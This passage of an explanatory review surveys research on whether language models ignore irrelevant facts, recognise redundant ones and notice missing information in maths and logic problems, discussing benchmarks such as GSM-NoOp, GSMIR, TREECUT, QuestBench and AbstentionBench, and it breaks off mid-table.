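They also tried changing the worked examples. In one version, all eight were variants of the same problem without the irrelevant statement, so the model only had to repeat the steps. Some models scored about the same as before, while a few that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot. In another version, the examples were different GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant statement. Llama3-8B did no better with these and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in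 *towards more rigorous evaluations*, point out that the first result is a problem for the paper's own explanation, since a system that matches patterns should benefit from eight near-copies of the problem.

Most of the statistical criticism of the paper concerns a different claim, that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a problem change. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found a significant decline in only 3 of the 25. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models and found a significant change in 8. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. This criticism does not weaken the GSM-NoOp result, because Długosz and colleagues did not study the irrelevant statements, and Ivanova and colleagues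 found that every model did significantly worse with them.

### A re-run with audited distractors

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the GSM-NoOp problems, and their paper describes no check that the added statements were irrelevant. In March 2026, other researchers rebuilt the test. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each template, using the three published GSM-NoOp examples as a guide, and 945 of the distractors were usable. The researchers then tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found a drop in accuracy almost identical to the original.

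Next, they had GPT-5.5 label each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labeled only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant, although the researchers had told Claude to avoid ambiguous ones. On those 117 problems, the models' accuracy was 0 to 2 points lower than without distractors, a difference that could be chance. Progress since 2024 can't explain why the difference was so small, because the researchers tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out.

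In one of the discarded distractors, a review changes three of Qasim's baskets from 3-pointers to 2-pointers. Suppose the rest of the problem gives Qasim ten 3-point baskets. A solver who ignores the review gets 30 points. A solver who accepts it counts seven baskets at 3 points and three at 2, and gets 27. The second answer is at least as good as the first, but it would count as wrong because the answer key comes from the problem without the distractor.

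One distractor that passed the audit says that a shop takes 15 per cent off orders of 50 or more anchors, but the problem is about a smaller order. If the order is for 20 anchors at $10 each, the price is $200. A solver who answers $170 has overlooked the 50-anchor minimum, and no reading of the text supports that answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues described this kind of mistake with discounts, but the models in the re-run rarely made it.

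### How much the re-run settles

The audited sample has only 117 problems, so a model whose true accuracy is 95 per cent can easily score four points above or below that. The margin is even wider because some of the problems share a template. The sample is large enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, but not one of two or three.

The audit itself is less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 also labelled the distractors and accepted 36 per cent of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two auditors' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' drop was also statistically indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Claude accepted, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's strictness.

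A more serious problem is that both auditors are language models. A distractor that models tend to use may well seem relevant to an auditor too, which would then call it ambiguous and remove it from the test. The audit could therefore keep the distractors that models easily ignore and remove the harder ones, even if a person would find those unambiguous. Human auditors who had not seen the models' answers would avoid this.

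Two published examples suggest that it happened. GPT-5.5 accepted a statement that Luis took three unpaid days off in February, because the question was about a later period. It rejected a statement that some goods were on sale for €12 each last month, because a solver might think that either price applied. If the question is about a purchase today, last month's price is as irrelevant as Luis's absences in February.

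The rejected statement also resembles one in the original experiment that led to a clear mistake. Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at today's prices, and the problem mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The problem asks what Liam should pay now, but o1-preview calculated the cost at last year's prices and answered $261.90. An audit that removes statements about old prices also removes errors like this one. The re-run is good evidence that clearly irrelevant statements do little harm to these models' accuracy, but it doesn't show that the other 828 statements were fair to use.

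Qu and Gomes found some loss of accuracy that a reasonable reading of the problem is unlikely to explain. In their rebuilt GSM-NoOp, they compared the tempting clauses with clauses meant only as filler. Filler that contained a number lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when the model wrote out its reasoning and by 6.7 when it answered directly. Filler with words such as "some" in place of the numbers had no measurable effect. The tempting clauses lowered accuracy about twice as much as the numerical filler with written reasoning, and one and a half times as much without it. So an irrelevant number alone can lower accuracy, though by much less than the 32 points GPT-4o lost in the original experiment.

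### The argument from communication

The researchers who did the re-run think the models' answers were often sensible. They argue that if someone mentions that 4 of the 20 apricots on a tree are unusually small, a reader will assume this matters, because otherwise there was no reason to mention it. Someone who buys fruit for a shop, for instance, might well leave undersized kiwis out of the count.

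Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024), in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, argue more generally that people write mathematics for other people, so a writer's choices carry information beyond their logical content. For example, writing 3x + 9 instead of 3(x + 3) gives the reader information, even though the two expressions are equal. They count logically extraneous information among the signals that can affect how a reader should interpret a problem, and suggest that some of what looks like fragility in language models is sensitivity to these signals.

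Their evidence comes from two experiments. In one, GPT-4o wrote word problems from pairs of equations that differed only in having their two sides swapped. When it later extracted the equation from each word problem, it recovered the original version 52 per cent of the time and the swapped version almost never. In the other, the usual order of the steps in a rule or proof was more predictable to four open models than nearly all the alternatives in nine cases out of ten. Models evidently pick up conventions of mathematical writing. But neither experiment involved an irrelevant fact, so the results make the charitable explanation of GSM-NoOp plausible without testing it.

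The communication argument applies better to some distractors than to others. *DIMSUM* (2025), a study of how the sentences in a maths problem relate to one another, distinguishes background information, which sets the scene or adds detail about something in the story, from truly irrelevant information. Its example of irrelevant information is a remark in GSM-IC about a brother's shoe size, which makes the text almost incoherent. Oliver's small kiwis are background, so a reader has more reason to think that they matter. If the argument is right, distractors on the problem's topic should do more harm, and Shi and colleagues found this in GSM-IC. But the simpler explanation, that overlapping words confuse the model, predicts the same result.

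Pattern matching and sensible reading are also hard to tell apart in principle. If nearly all the numbers in a model's training problems were needed, then "use every number" is both a statistical pattern and a convention that a competent reader of school problems would know. A better test is whether the solver gives up the convention when the text rules it out.

By that test, the three published examples differ. Leaving out Oliver's small kiwis is defensible, though a little strained because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The right answer is $60, because giving a loaf away doesn't change what it cost, but the word "if" makes the donation look like part of the question. Liam's problem asks what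 he should pay now, so nothing in its wording makes the extra fact look relevant.

The worked examples whose solutions left out irrelevant statements also count against the charitable explanation. After eight of them, a cooperative reader would have realised that this questioner adds remarks that don't matter. Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did not adjust, but both are small models and may be poor at learning from examples.

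### Using the fact without saying so

Even if it is reasonable to leave out the small kiwis, a solver can say that it has done so. The answer "190, or 185 without the five small ones" is useful to the questioner on either reading and takes only a few more words. But o1-mini wrote that "we need to subtract them", which presents a guess about the questioner's meaning as a step in the arithmetic. On this view, the model's fault is that it hid the choice. This seems the stronger position for distractors like Qasim's baskets, where the questioner could want either answer. It does not justify the answer to Liam's problem.

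GSM-NoOp and its re-run both took the last number in a response as the answer, so a model could not earn credit for pointing out the ambiguity. The expected answer is 190, so "190, or 185 without the five small ones" would count as wrong and "185, or 190 with the small ones" would count as right.

Ivanova and colleagues suggest telling models that some information might be irrelevant. If the errors come from relying too much on the questioner to include only relevant facts, this warning should remove most of them. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that code-davinci-002 had lost. That model is now very old, and the GSM-IC distractors are less ambiguous than many in GSM-NoOp, so the suggestion is still worth testing.

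### The age of the captain

Children also use numbers that have nothing to do with the question. In a French study from 1980, first- and second-graders read that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and were asked how old the captain was. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* that 78 per cent of the children combined the numbers, for example by adding them to get 36. Unlike Oliver's problem, this one doesn't give enough information to solve it, and both of its numbers are irrelevant.

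The children may have known that the answer was absurd. In class, a maths problem nearly always has a numerical answer, and a pupil who does something with the given numbers is often right. Schoenfeld, a researcher in mathematics education, called this the "suspension of sense-making". This explanation resembles the communication argument, since the pupil gives the kind of answer that the teacher seems to want.

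Strohmaier and colleagues wanted to know whether language models behave the same way. They reviewed 213 studies of models solving word problems and found that the most popular problem sets, led by GSM8K, consist mainly of standard problems, which a solver can answer by applying arithmetic to the given numbers without thinking about the situation. They then tested five OpenAI models on 287 problems, five times each. One researcher read and classified all 7,175 answers, and a second rater checked 8 per cent of them.

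o3 solved all 213 standard problems. Another 27 required some knowledge of the real world. For example, four planks of 2.5 metres yield eight one-metre planks, not ten, because a carpenter can't join the half-metre leftovers. GPT-3.5-turbo took such facts into account in 47 per cent of its answers, and o3 did so in 85 per cent.

A further 27 problems had no meaningful answer, because information was missing or the situation was impossible. All five models declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly on problems like the captain's, where the question is obviously unrelated to the numbers. Even GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, replied that the animals did not determine the captain's age. The problem is famous, so the models may have seen it discussed in training. They did worse when the defect was harder to spot. GPT-5 repaired the problem, by adapting it or making an assumption, in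 24 per cent of its answers, but o3 calculated an answer 29 per cent of the time without indicating that anything was wrong. These figures come from only 27 problems, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that models, like many pupils, have learned to solve word problems without making sense of them. They attribute this partly to training on standard problems and partly to the way models generate text, one word fragment at a time. Their results don't establish the second explanation, since pupils who understand the situation make the same mistake. Every prompt also began by telling the models that they were solving a mathematical word problem, which gave them a reason to follow classroom rules. The researchers expect that training or prompting models to check problems against reality would improve the results.

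A calculated answer therefore doesn't show whether the model missed the defect or noticed it and carried on. For example, GPT-4.1 once worked out that a girl called Jill had −3 peaches, remarked that this was unusual, and continued with the calculation.

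## Can models say which facts a problem does not need?

Models can often pick out an irrelevant fact when asked, but they are much worse at recognising that a problem contains nothing unnecessary. In a 2024 test, GPT-3.5 identified about three quarters of the irrelevant sentences. In a later test on mathematical proofs, the lowest false-alarm rate of any model was 38 per cent.

### Identifying a sentence and still using it

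GPT-3.5 performed well despite the distractors in GSM-IC, probably because many of them had little to do with the story. Jiang, Huang and colleagues therefore built a harder set, GSMIR, in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024). They added sentences to 500 GSM8K problems that matched each problem's theme but contained only an unneeded number or an opinion. In one problem, Enrique sells six shirts, and the added sentence gives his view that selling seven a day would maximise profit. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent on the original problems to 55.2 per cent on GSMIR.

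In a separate prompt, Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether each problem contained irrelevant information and, if so, what it was. The model correctly identified the inserted sentence up to 74.9 per cent of the time. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model failed 538 problems that it had solved without the sentence, but when asked, it identified the sentence in 378 of them (70.3 per cent). With prompts whose examples gave only answers, it identified the sentence in 232 of 304 such problems (76.3 per cent).

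These shares are close to the overall identification rate. If being able to identify the irrelevant sentence had protected the model from errors, most of the errors would have been on problems where it couldn't. Its ability to identify the sentence was apparently almost unrelated to its ability to solve the problem correctly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model can identify irrelevant information but cannot exclude it. That goes a little too far, because the model identified the sentence and solved the problem in separate replies, and it may not have considered relevance at all while solving.

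*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes tests in which small reasoning models classified pieces of unhelpful reasoning. They recognised irrelevant reasoning fairly well, and larger models did better. But the models were much worse at recognising incorrect reasoning than at solving the same problem from scratch.

### Removing facts before solving

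One remedy, from Jiang and colleagues, is to have the model assess each clause, rewrite the problem without the clauses it considers irrelevant, and solve the new version. With chain-of-thought prompting, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSMIR from 50.2 to 74.9 per cent, close to its 79.3 per cent on the original problems. A general instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which had helped in Shi and colleagues' tests, lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons.

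The model might remove a fact it needs. Jiang and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because the model named something other than the inserted sentence as irrelevant in only 2.2 per cent of problems. But every problem in GSMIR had an inserted sentence, so a model that always looked for something to remove would usually have found the right thing. The figure doesn't show how often the model would remove a needed fact from a problem without an inserted sentence.

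Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, keep the whole problem and add advice about it. Their method, I³C, has three steps:

1. A small language model turns each fact and the question into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A fact becomes a candidate for removal if its similarity to the question, or its average similarity to the other facts, is below 0.5.
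2. A larger model judges whether each candidate is relevant to the question.
3. The larger model solves the problem with these judgements in its prompt and an instruction to ignore the irrelevant facts.

The first step flagged two thirds of all facts as possibly irrelevant, including 98.6 per cent of those that were irrelevant, so the larger model still had to do most of the filtering.

On two-step GSM-IC problems, I³C raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 87.0 to 92.7 per cent. Deleting the facts that the model judged irrelevant raised it only to 89.2 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to mistaken deletions. In one longer problem, a cobbler mends three pairs of shoes an hour, works eight hours a day from Monday to Thursday, and works from 8 to 11 on Friday. The correct total for the week is 105 pairs. The model judged the Friday hours irrelevant, and deleting them reduced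 the total to 96, but the model made a further mistake and answered 24. With I³C, the prompt contained the same wrong judgment, but the model used the Friday hours anyway and answered 105.

I³C also improved accuracy on SingleEq, another set of school problems, which has no irrelevant facts. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 90.3 to 97.8 per cent, a larger gain than on GSM-IC. One likely reason is that the judgements can contain part of a solution. In a problem about an actress, for example, the model worked out the right answer while explaining why a fact was irrelevant. Because the final prompt includes these judgements, the model can start with part of the solution, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence that it had identified the right facts.

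### Why redundancy is harder to judge

An irrelevant fact often looks out of place, but a redundant fact is on topic because it can help to solve the problem. A solver can recognise it as redundant only by reaching the answer without it. In Mia's problem, "They cost $12 in total" is closely related to the question about change, so a method that looks for unrelated sentences is unlikely to flag it. The solver has to notice that the price and the count give the same total.

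The GMAT, an admissions exam for business schools, has a type of question that requires this kind of reasoning. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the GMAT* (2024) reproduces the format, which gives a question and two statements and asks which statements are sufficient to answer it. If neither answer is possible without the statements, the options correspond exactly to the roles a fact can have:

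| Correct option | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only statement 1 is sufficient alone | Essential | Irrelevant |
| Only statement 2 is sufficient alone | Irrelevant | Essential |
| Both are sufficient together, neither alone | Essential | Essential |
| Each is sufficient alone | Redundant | Redundant |
| Both together are not sufficient | The problem is insufficient | The problem is insufficient |

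Suppose the question is whether *x* is greater than 5. Statement 1 says that *x* = 7, and statement 2 says that *x* > 3. Statement 2 is irrelevant, even though it is about *x*, because it can't answer the question and statement 1 is enough without it. If statement 2 said *x* > 6 instead, either statement would be enough, and each would make the other redundant. Changing one digit changes the role of both statements, and their wording doesn't show this.

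### Selecting the premises of a conclusion

Logic problems can directly test whether a model can identify which facts matter. The model receives a conclusion and a list of premises, and selects the premises that the conclusion needs. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) uses statements such as "All wugs are blumps", with invented words so that models cannot infer the answer from the topic. For example, if all *b* are *c* and all *b* are *d*, then some *c* are *d* (assuming that some *b* exist), so a further premise that all *a* are *b* is unnecessary.

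Small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on this task, outperformed GPT-4o and o3-mini, so general ability at the time did not guarantee success. But Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the problems so that each conclusion followed from only one minimal set of premises. This made the scoring unambiguous, but it also meant the test had irrelevant premises and no redundant ones.

A similar task at SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems, was to select the relevant premises of short logical arguments. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report that a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, did very well in English, scoring an F1 of 98.9 without any special method. Some of the distractors were easy to rule out, such as "The sky is blue", an example from *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026). Across twelve languages the F1 fell to 87.8,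 and the model often chose distractors related in meaning to the real premises.

Muhamad and colleagues also built a method that rewrites each argument in a standard form and applies fixed rules. In English, the statements it selected differed from the answer key in 16 of 190 problems, mostly because general statements overlapped. In one case, it was marked wrong for leaving out a statement that the conclusion did not strictly need.

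Models can also invent premises. When the models in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* made a wrong selection that contained no unnecessary premises, they often produced well-formed premises that were not in the problem.

### Deleting a redundant or an essential rule

Another approach is to delete a rule and see whether the model changes its answer only when it should. Bao and Fu (2026) do this with small systems of rules in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*. In their main example, Anne is green or blue. Anyone green is cold, and so is anyone blue. Cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are cold and nice. The model has to say whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice.

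Deleting the rule that young people are cold changes none of the answers, but deleting the rule that young people are nice makes the conclusion that Anne is nice count as false, because nothing else supports it. Bao and Fu trained three small models on 80 original examples and tested them on 20 others and their variants.

| Model | Original rules (%) | Redundant rule deleted (%) | Essential rule deleted (%) | Contradictory fact added (%) |
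|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 29.5 | 0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 100 | 100 | 25.0 | 0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 100 | 100 | 25.0 | 0 |

Bao and Fu describe the scores after essential information was deleted as near chance, but guessing between true and false would give 50 per cent. The models mostly kept giving the answer they had given before the deletion. Bao and Fu suggest that the models had learned a standard chain of conclusions and completed it even when a step was missing.

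A simpler explanation is that the models had learned only to answer "true". All four answers to the original example are "true", and they stay true when the redundant rule is deleted. In a later sample of 42 questions with a redundant rule deleted, the correct answer was always "true". When a fact contradicts the rules, all four answers in the published example count as false. A model that always answered "true" would therefore score 100 per cent on the original example, 100 per cent after a redundant deletion and 0 per cent with a contradictory fact. It would score 25 per cent after an essential deletion that left only one of the four conclusions true, such as deleting the rule that cold people are rough. The perfect scores after a redundant deletion are no evidence that the models recognised the rule as unnecessary.

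The test also counts a conclusion as false if the remaining rules don't support it. Strictly, without the rule about being nice, Anne might or might not be nice, so the problem gives insufficient information. Bao and Fu checked a sample with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean proved all 22 of the "true" conclusions left after an essential deletion but could refute none of the 20 "false" ones. An "unknown" option, like the one in *QMFOL*, would have avoided this.

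The rule that young people are cold is irrelevant rather than redundant by the definition used here. A solver can apply it only after showing that Anne is young, which requires first showing that she is cold, so the rule can never help to reach any of the four conclusions. This example shows that an irrelevant fact can look exactly like the facts around it.

### False alarms in mathematical proofs

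*RHIM*, a benchmark listed for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, tests redundancy in mathematics directly. It contains 200 proof problems with verified answers about which hypotheses, or stated assumptions, are redundant. The models tested include DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, all of which now have successors. There are three tasks:

| Task | Measure | Range across models (%) |
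|---|---|---|
| Detecting whether a hypothesis is redundant | False alarms | 38–99.5 |
| Identifying the redundant hypothesis | Correct answers | 32–64 |
| Verifying a proof | Invalid proofs accepted | 23–34.5 |

In mathematics, a redundant hypothesis is usually one that a theorem doesn't need, so the term can cover both redundant and irrelevant facts. Suppose a theorem states that a function has a maximum if it is continuous and differentiable on the interval from 0 to 1, including both endpoints. We can drop "continuous", because differentiable functions are always continuous, or drop "differentiable", because continuity is enough. But we have to keep the endpoints, because without them the function *f*(*x*) = *x* gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches a maximum.

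False alarms matter more than missed redundancies because calling the endpoints redundant makes the theorem false, whereas overlooking the redundancy only leaves it longer than necessary. With word problems, a false alarm can leave a solvable one without enough information, as it did with the cobbler's Friday hours.

False alarms also make correct reports hard to trust. Suppose one theorem in ten has a redundant hypothesis and a model detects all of these. If its false-alarm rate is 38 per cent, more than three quarters of its reports of redundancy are still wrong. At a rate of 99.5 per cent, a model reports redundancy almost regardless of the problem. Asking about redundancy may lead a model to assume that there is some, much as mentioning that some kiwis are small may lead it to assume that size matters.

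The identification scores range from 32 to 64 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for random guessing. The description in the benchmark's own summary, "barely above" guessing, is fair for the lowest score, since 32 per cent on 200 problems could almost be luck, but the highest is about two and a half times the guessing rate. A model could therefore be fairly good at choosing the least necessary hypothesis when there is one, yet poor at recognising when there is none.

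The verification results suggest one reason for the false alarms. To confirm that a hypothesis is redundant, a model has to prove the theorem without it and check the proof. If the model accepts between a quarter and a third of invalid proofs, it will sometimes accept a proof that implicitly relies on that hypothesis.

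## How often do models notice that a needed fact is missing?

When a maths problem lacked a needed fact and the prompt didn't hint at this, five leading reasoning models of 2025 asked for the fact about a quarter of the time. When they were told to ask if necessary, they did so about half the time. Results in other tests ranged from almost never to almost always. They depend largely on how much reasoning it takes to find the gap and whether the prompt mentions that something may be missing.

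### Gaps in long chains of reasoning

*TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) avoids the risk of deleting a redundant fact by using a program to build the problems. In one problem, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. The question is what the sandwich costs. A solver can work out that an egg costs $8 and the sandwich $11.

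The program stores the prices as a tree, so only one path leads from a stated price to any other item. Deleting the sentence that links eggs to burgers cuts the only path to the sandwich. Under the remaining text, the sandwich costs $11 if an egg costs $8 and $14 if an egg costs $9, so the problem is provably insufficient. The arithmetic is easy because all prices are whole numbers from 5 to 15 and no sentence multiplies a price by more than three.

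The prompt included an instruction to point out when a problem didn't give enough information. The table shows how often three models, tested in February 2025, solved the complete problems and recognised that the others were missing information. Reading the stated price counts as a step, and each percentage comes from 100 problems.

| Steps | GPT-4o, solved (%) | GPT-4o, gap recognised (%) | o3-mini, solved (%) | o3-mini, gap recognised (%) | Llama 3.1 70B, solved (%) | Llama 3.1 70B, gap recognised (%) |
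|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 86 | 100 | 58 | 95 | 78 |
| 4 | 94 | 81 | 100 | 77 | 82 | 65 |
| 6 | 85 | 55 | 100 | 82 | 83 | 37 |
| 8 | 84 | 39 | 100 | 77 | 76 | 37 |

On eight-step problems, GPT-4o solved 84 per cent of the complete ones but noticed that a fact was missing in only 39 per cent of the incomplete ones. It called just 2 per cent of complete problems unsolvable, so almost all its errors about whether a problem could be solved were missed gaps. Weak arithmetic can't explain why o3-mini missed gaps, because the model solved every complete problem. It did worst on the shortest problems, where it tended to fill the gap with an assumption.

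In eight-step problems, GPT-4o gave an answer despite the gap more than 60 per cent of the time when the gap was near the middle of the path, and less than half the time when it was near either end. Adding two irrelevant items that were not on the path made the model more likely to overlook the gap.

Li and colleagues tested a related skill in *QuestBench*. They removed one value from each problem and asked the model to choose, from a list of questions, one whose answer would make the problem solvable. The logic problems consist of rules about Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the model chooses which of her traits to ask about. The planning problems involve moving blocks whose starting arrangement is only partly known. The model has to ask for whatever it still needs to know to choose the shortest plan, though sometimes it already has enough information.

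The table gives the share of correct choices without worked examples, from tests between June 2024 and March 2025.

| Model | Logic (%) | Planning (%) | School maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 86.8 |

The maths problems were easier partly because they had fewer choices, an average of 3.5 compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning. They also needed little searching. A simple program that follows the links between facts to a depth of three chose correctly in 86 per cent of the maths problems but only 39 per cent of the logic problems.

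To check whether models failed because they couldn't solve the underlying problems, Li and colleagues rescored each model on only the problems it had solved in some complete version. The logic scores hardly changed, and they concluded that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to know what to ask. But this filter was weak in logic, where answers are either true or false and a model had to solve only one of several versions. Even Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, passed it on 1,101 of 1,150 problems. The filter was much stricter in planning, where GPT-4o's score rose from 24.5 to 33.4 per cent. Difficulty with the underlying problem therefore explains some of GPT-4o's wrong choices in planning, but not most of them.

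### Asking without being told to

Both of these tests tell the model that a fact may be missing, which people who use a model seldom do. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this warning. Its dataset, CRITIC-math, comes from two collections of math problems, MATH-500 and the harder Omni-MATH. DeepSeek-R1 split each problem into premises and a goal. The researchers removed one premise at random, and DeepSeek-R1 rewrote what was left. One rewritten problem was "A bicycle is traveling. What is the bicycle's speed expressed in inches per second?"

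DeepSeek-R1 then checked whether each problem was incomplete, and had to give at least two ways of understanding and solving it. People reviewed a sample.

In August 2025, five reasoning models received each problem twice, once by itself and once with an instruction to ask a clarifying question if they needed information. The table shows how often they asked on 380 MATH-500 problems that were missing a premise. The last column shows how often they asked on complete problems.

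| Model | Problem alone (%) | With instruction (%) | Needless questions, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 34.2 | 55.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7, with thinking | 33.7 | 53.4 | 2.5 |
| o3-mini | 27.4 | 50.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 21.6 | 51.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.1 | 48.7 | 1.2 |

On the Omni-MATH problems, the models asked 19 to 32 per cent of the time without the instruction and 44 to 53 per cent with it. Needless questions rose to between 4 and 8 per cent. Huang and colleagues also found that models asked less often as problems became harder, and that their questions were usually about the information that was actually missing.

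These figures probably understate how often the models abstained, because a model got credit only for asking a question. A reply that nobody could work out the bicycle's speed would not have counted. Some of the models that failed to ask had also noted in their reasoning that a fact was missing.

CRITIC-math includes a second kind of incomplete problem, which states facts but asks nothing, such as "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." When DeepSeek-R1 was given such statements from MATH-500 with no instruction, it asked what the user wanted only 4 per cent of the time. The models usually made up a question and answered it. No fact is missing here, but the behaviour suggests a strong tendency to treat every prompt as containing a problem to solve.

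### Vague, altered and narrowed facts

Deleting a fact is not the only way to make a problem insufficient. For the Missing-Premise Benchmark, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, mapped how the facts in a problem lead to its answer, chose one that the solution depended on, and damaged it. A language model rewrote the result so that it read naturally. Three experts with graduate degrees then checked the final 274 problems, which cover mathematics, logic and everyday situations. The benchmark's scores distinguish six kinds of damage:

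| Damage | Original fact | Damaged fact |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship removed | Rekha sits between Shalini and Neetu | Rekha sits with Shalini and Neetu |
| Relationship made vague | The man is the son of Jayant's wife's father | The man belongs to Jayant's wife's father's extended family |
| Number removed | A right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2 | Right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them |
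| Entity replaced | An equation contains *c*, which the question asks about | The equation contains an unexplained *z* instead |
| Qualifier replaced | Raja does not use white | Raja does not use white when it is raining |
| Condition narrowed | A definition covers every positive integer | The definition covers positive integers below 10 |

One problem states the points for right and wrong answers in a contest where Olivia answers all ten questions and scores 29. With the original points, seven of her answers were right. Without them, nine could also have been right, if each right answer earned 4 points and each wrong one lost 7.

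A response scores 0 if it makes up the missing information without saying so, 25 if it gives a definite answer but states the assumption behind it, 50 if it abstains, 75 if it gives the answer in terms of the unknown quantity, and 100 if it asks for the missing fact. In results from August 2026, GPT-5 had the highest average of the models tested, at 20.1. Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning scored 12.3, QwQ-32B 9.8, DeepSeek-R1 6.2, and Llama-3.3-70B 4.1.

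These averages put an upper limit on how often each model avoided a definite answer, but they are not percentages of gaps noticed. Every response that avoids a definite answer scores at least 50, so GPT-5 can have avoided one on no more than 40 per cent of the problems, and DeepSeek-R1 on no more than 12 per cent. An answer that states its assumption, such as "Assuming that a notebook costs $3, she gets $8 back", would score only 25, although it tells the user exactly what is uncertain.

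For some of the damaged problems, a reader can still make a sensible guess. In the last row of the table, [*n*] is defined as the sum of the factors of *n*, and the question asks for 11. The factors of 11 add up to 12, and those of 12 add up to 28. Because the definition is limited to numbers below 10, [11] strictly has no meaning, but a cooperative reader might well assume that the same rule applies and answer 28. A better response would give 28 and mention the limit. Olivia's contest gives no basis for a similar guess, because nothing in the text favours one set of point values over another.

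### Does a larger model notice more?

*AbstentionBench* gives the broadest comparison of models. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and made three more, with over 35,000 questions in total on which a model should abstain. They sorted these into six scenarios: underspecified context, stale information, questions with no known answer, false premises ("Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?"), subjective questions, and questions whose intent is unclear (for example, because they don't say which country they are about).

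The three new datasets come from GSM8K, the mathematics questions in MMLU (a general exam benchmark), and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in each problem. Mia's problem would become "How much change does she get?", which leaves a much more obvious gap than removing one fact from a chain of prices. They used an automatic rule to make these cuts, so a few of the remaining questions may still be answerable.

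In June 2025, they reported the average recall of 20 models across all the datasets. Qwen2.5-32B came first with 71 per cent, followed by GPT-4o with 69. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 allow a direct comparison:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correct on answerable questions (%) | Abstention recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 70 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 74 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 74 | 68 |

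A model fifty times larger had a recall only two points higher. Most models rarely abstained when they should have answered. But the LLM judge could see whether each question called for abstention, which may have made its verdicts more favourable to the models.

This average combines very different tasks. Models had nearly perfect recall on one set of questions about things nobody knows, and nearly zero on *MediQ*, a set of medical questions from which the testers had deleted all the details about the patient. *MediQ* questions are multiple-choice with no option to abstain, and this format may itself encourage a model to choose an answer.

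Model size made a large difference when finding the gap took several steps of reasoning. In Ouyang's two-step problems, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 78 per cent of the gaps and the 8B version only 21 per cent. In the shortened GSM8K problems, models that solved more of the complete versions also tended to abstain more often on the incomplete ones. The finding that size hardly matters therefore holds as an average over many kinds of unanswerable question, but it shouldn't be applied to missing facts in mathematics.

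### Flawed problems in research mathematics

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems with accidental flaws, unlike the deliberate gaps in the studies so far. The researchers collected new problems from mathematicians, and reviewers rejected some because the statement contradicted itself, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. The researchers turned 99 of these rejected problems into a separate test. A response counts as correct only if it identifies the flaw, so refusing without a mathematical reason gets no credit.

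The table shows May 2026 results for seven of the eleven models. Each model tried every problem three times. The last column gives each model's average score on 340 valid problems at graduate or research level.

| Model | Flaw identified, average (%) | Flaw identified at least once in three tries (%) | Valid problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
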